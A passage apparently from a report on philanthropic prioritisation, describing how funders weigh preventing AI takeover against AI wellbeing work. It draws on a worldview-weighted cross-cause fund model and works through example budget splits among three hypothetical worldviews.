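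Some grantmakers weigh both aims within a single project. In a discussion under *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a funder of AI wellbeing work said that averting takeover counts in a project's favour, but less than wellbeing does. A commenter worried that building the field broadly would mostly attract people who study whether today's AI systems are conscious or how to improve their welfare in the short term. If so, a grant could be budgeted as Flourishing but do little for the far future.

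The most explicit method comes from a fund that compares broader causes. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, launched it in May to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The first round distributed more than $700,000. Webster explains in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's model scores each option under many worldviews, which combine moral commitments with beliefs about how the world works. The model weights each worldview, allows for diminishing returns, and combines the results in several ways because no single way is generally accepted.

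The foundation could treat Ada, Hugo and Clara as three such worldviews. If it found them equally plausible, it could let each direct a third of the field's budget. If Flourishing is 30 times less tractable, they would give it 77%, 29% and 3% of their shares, or 36% of the whole budget. If the foundation instead let Clara direct half the budget and the others a quarter each, Flourishing would get 28%. Both figures are far above the narrow estimate of what Flourishing gets now, but they leave most of the money with survival.
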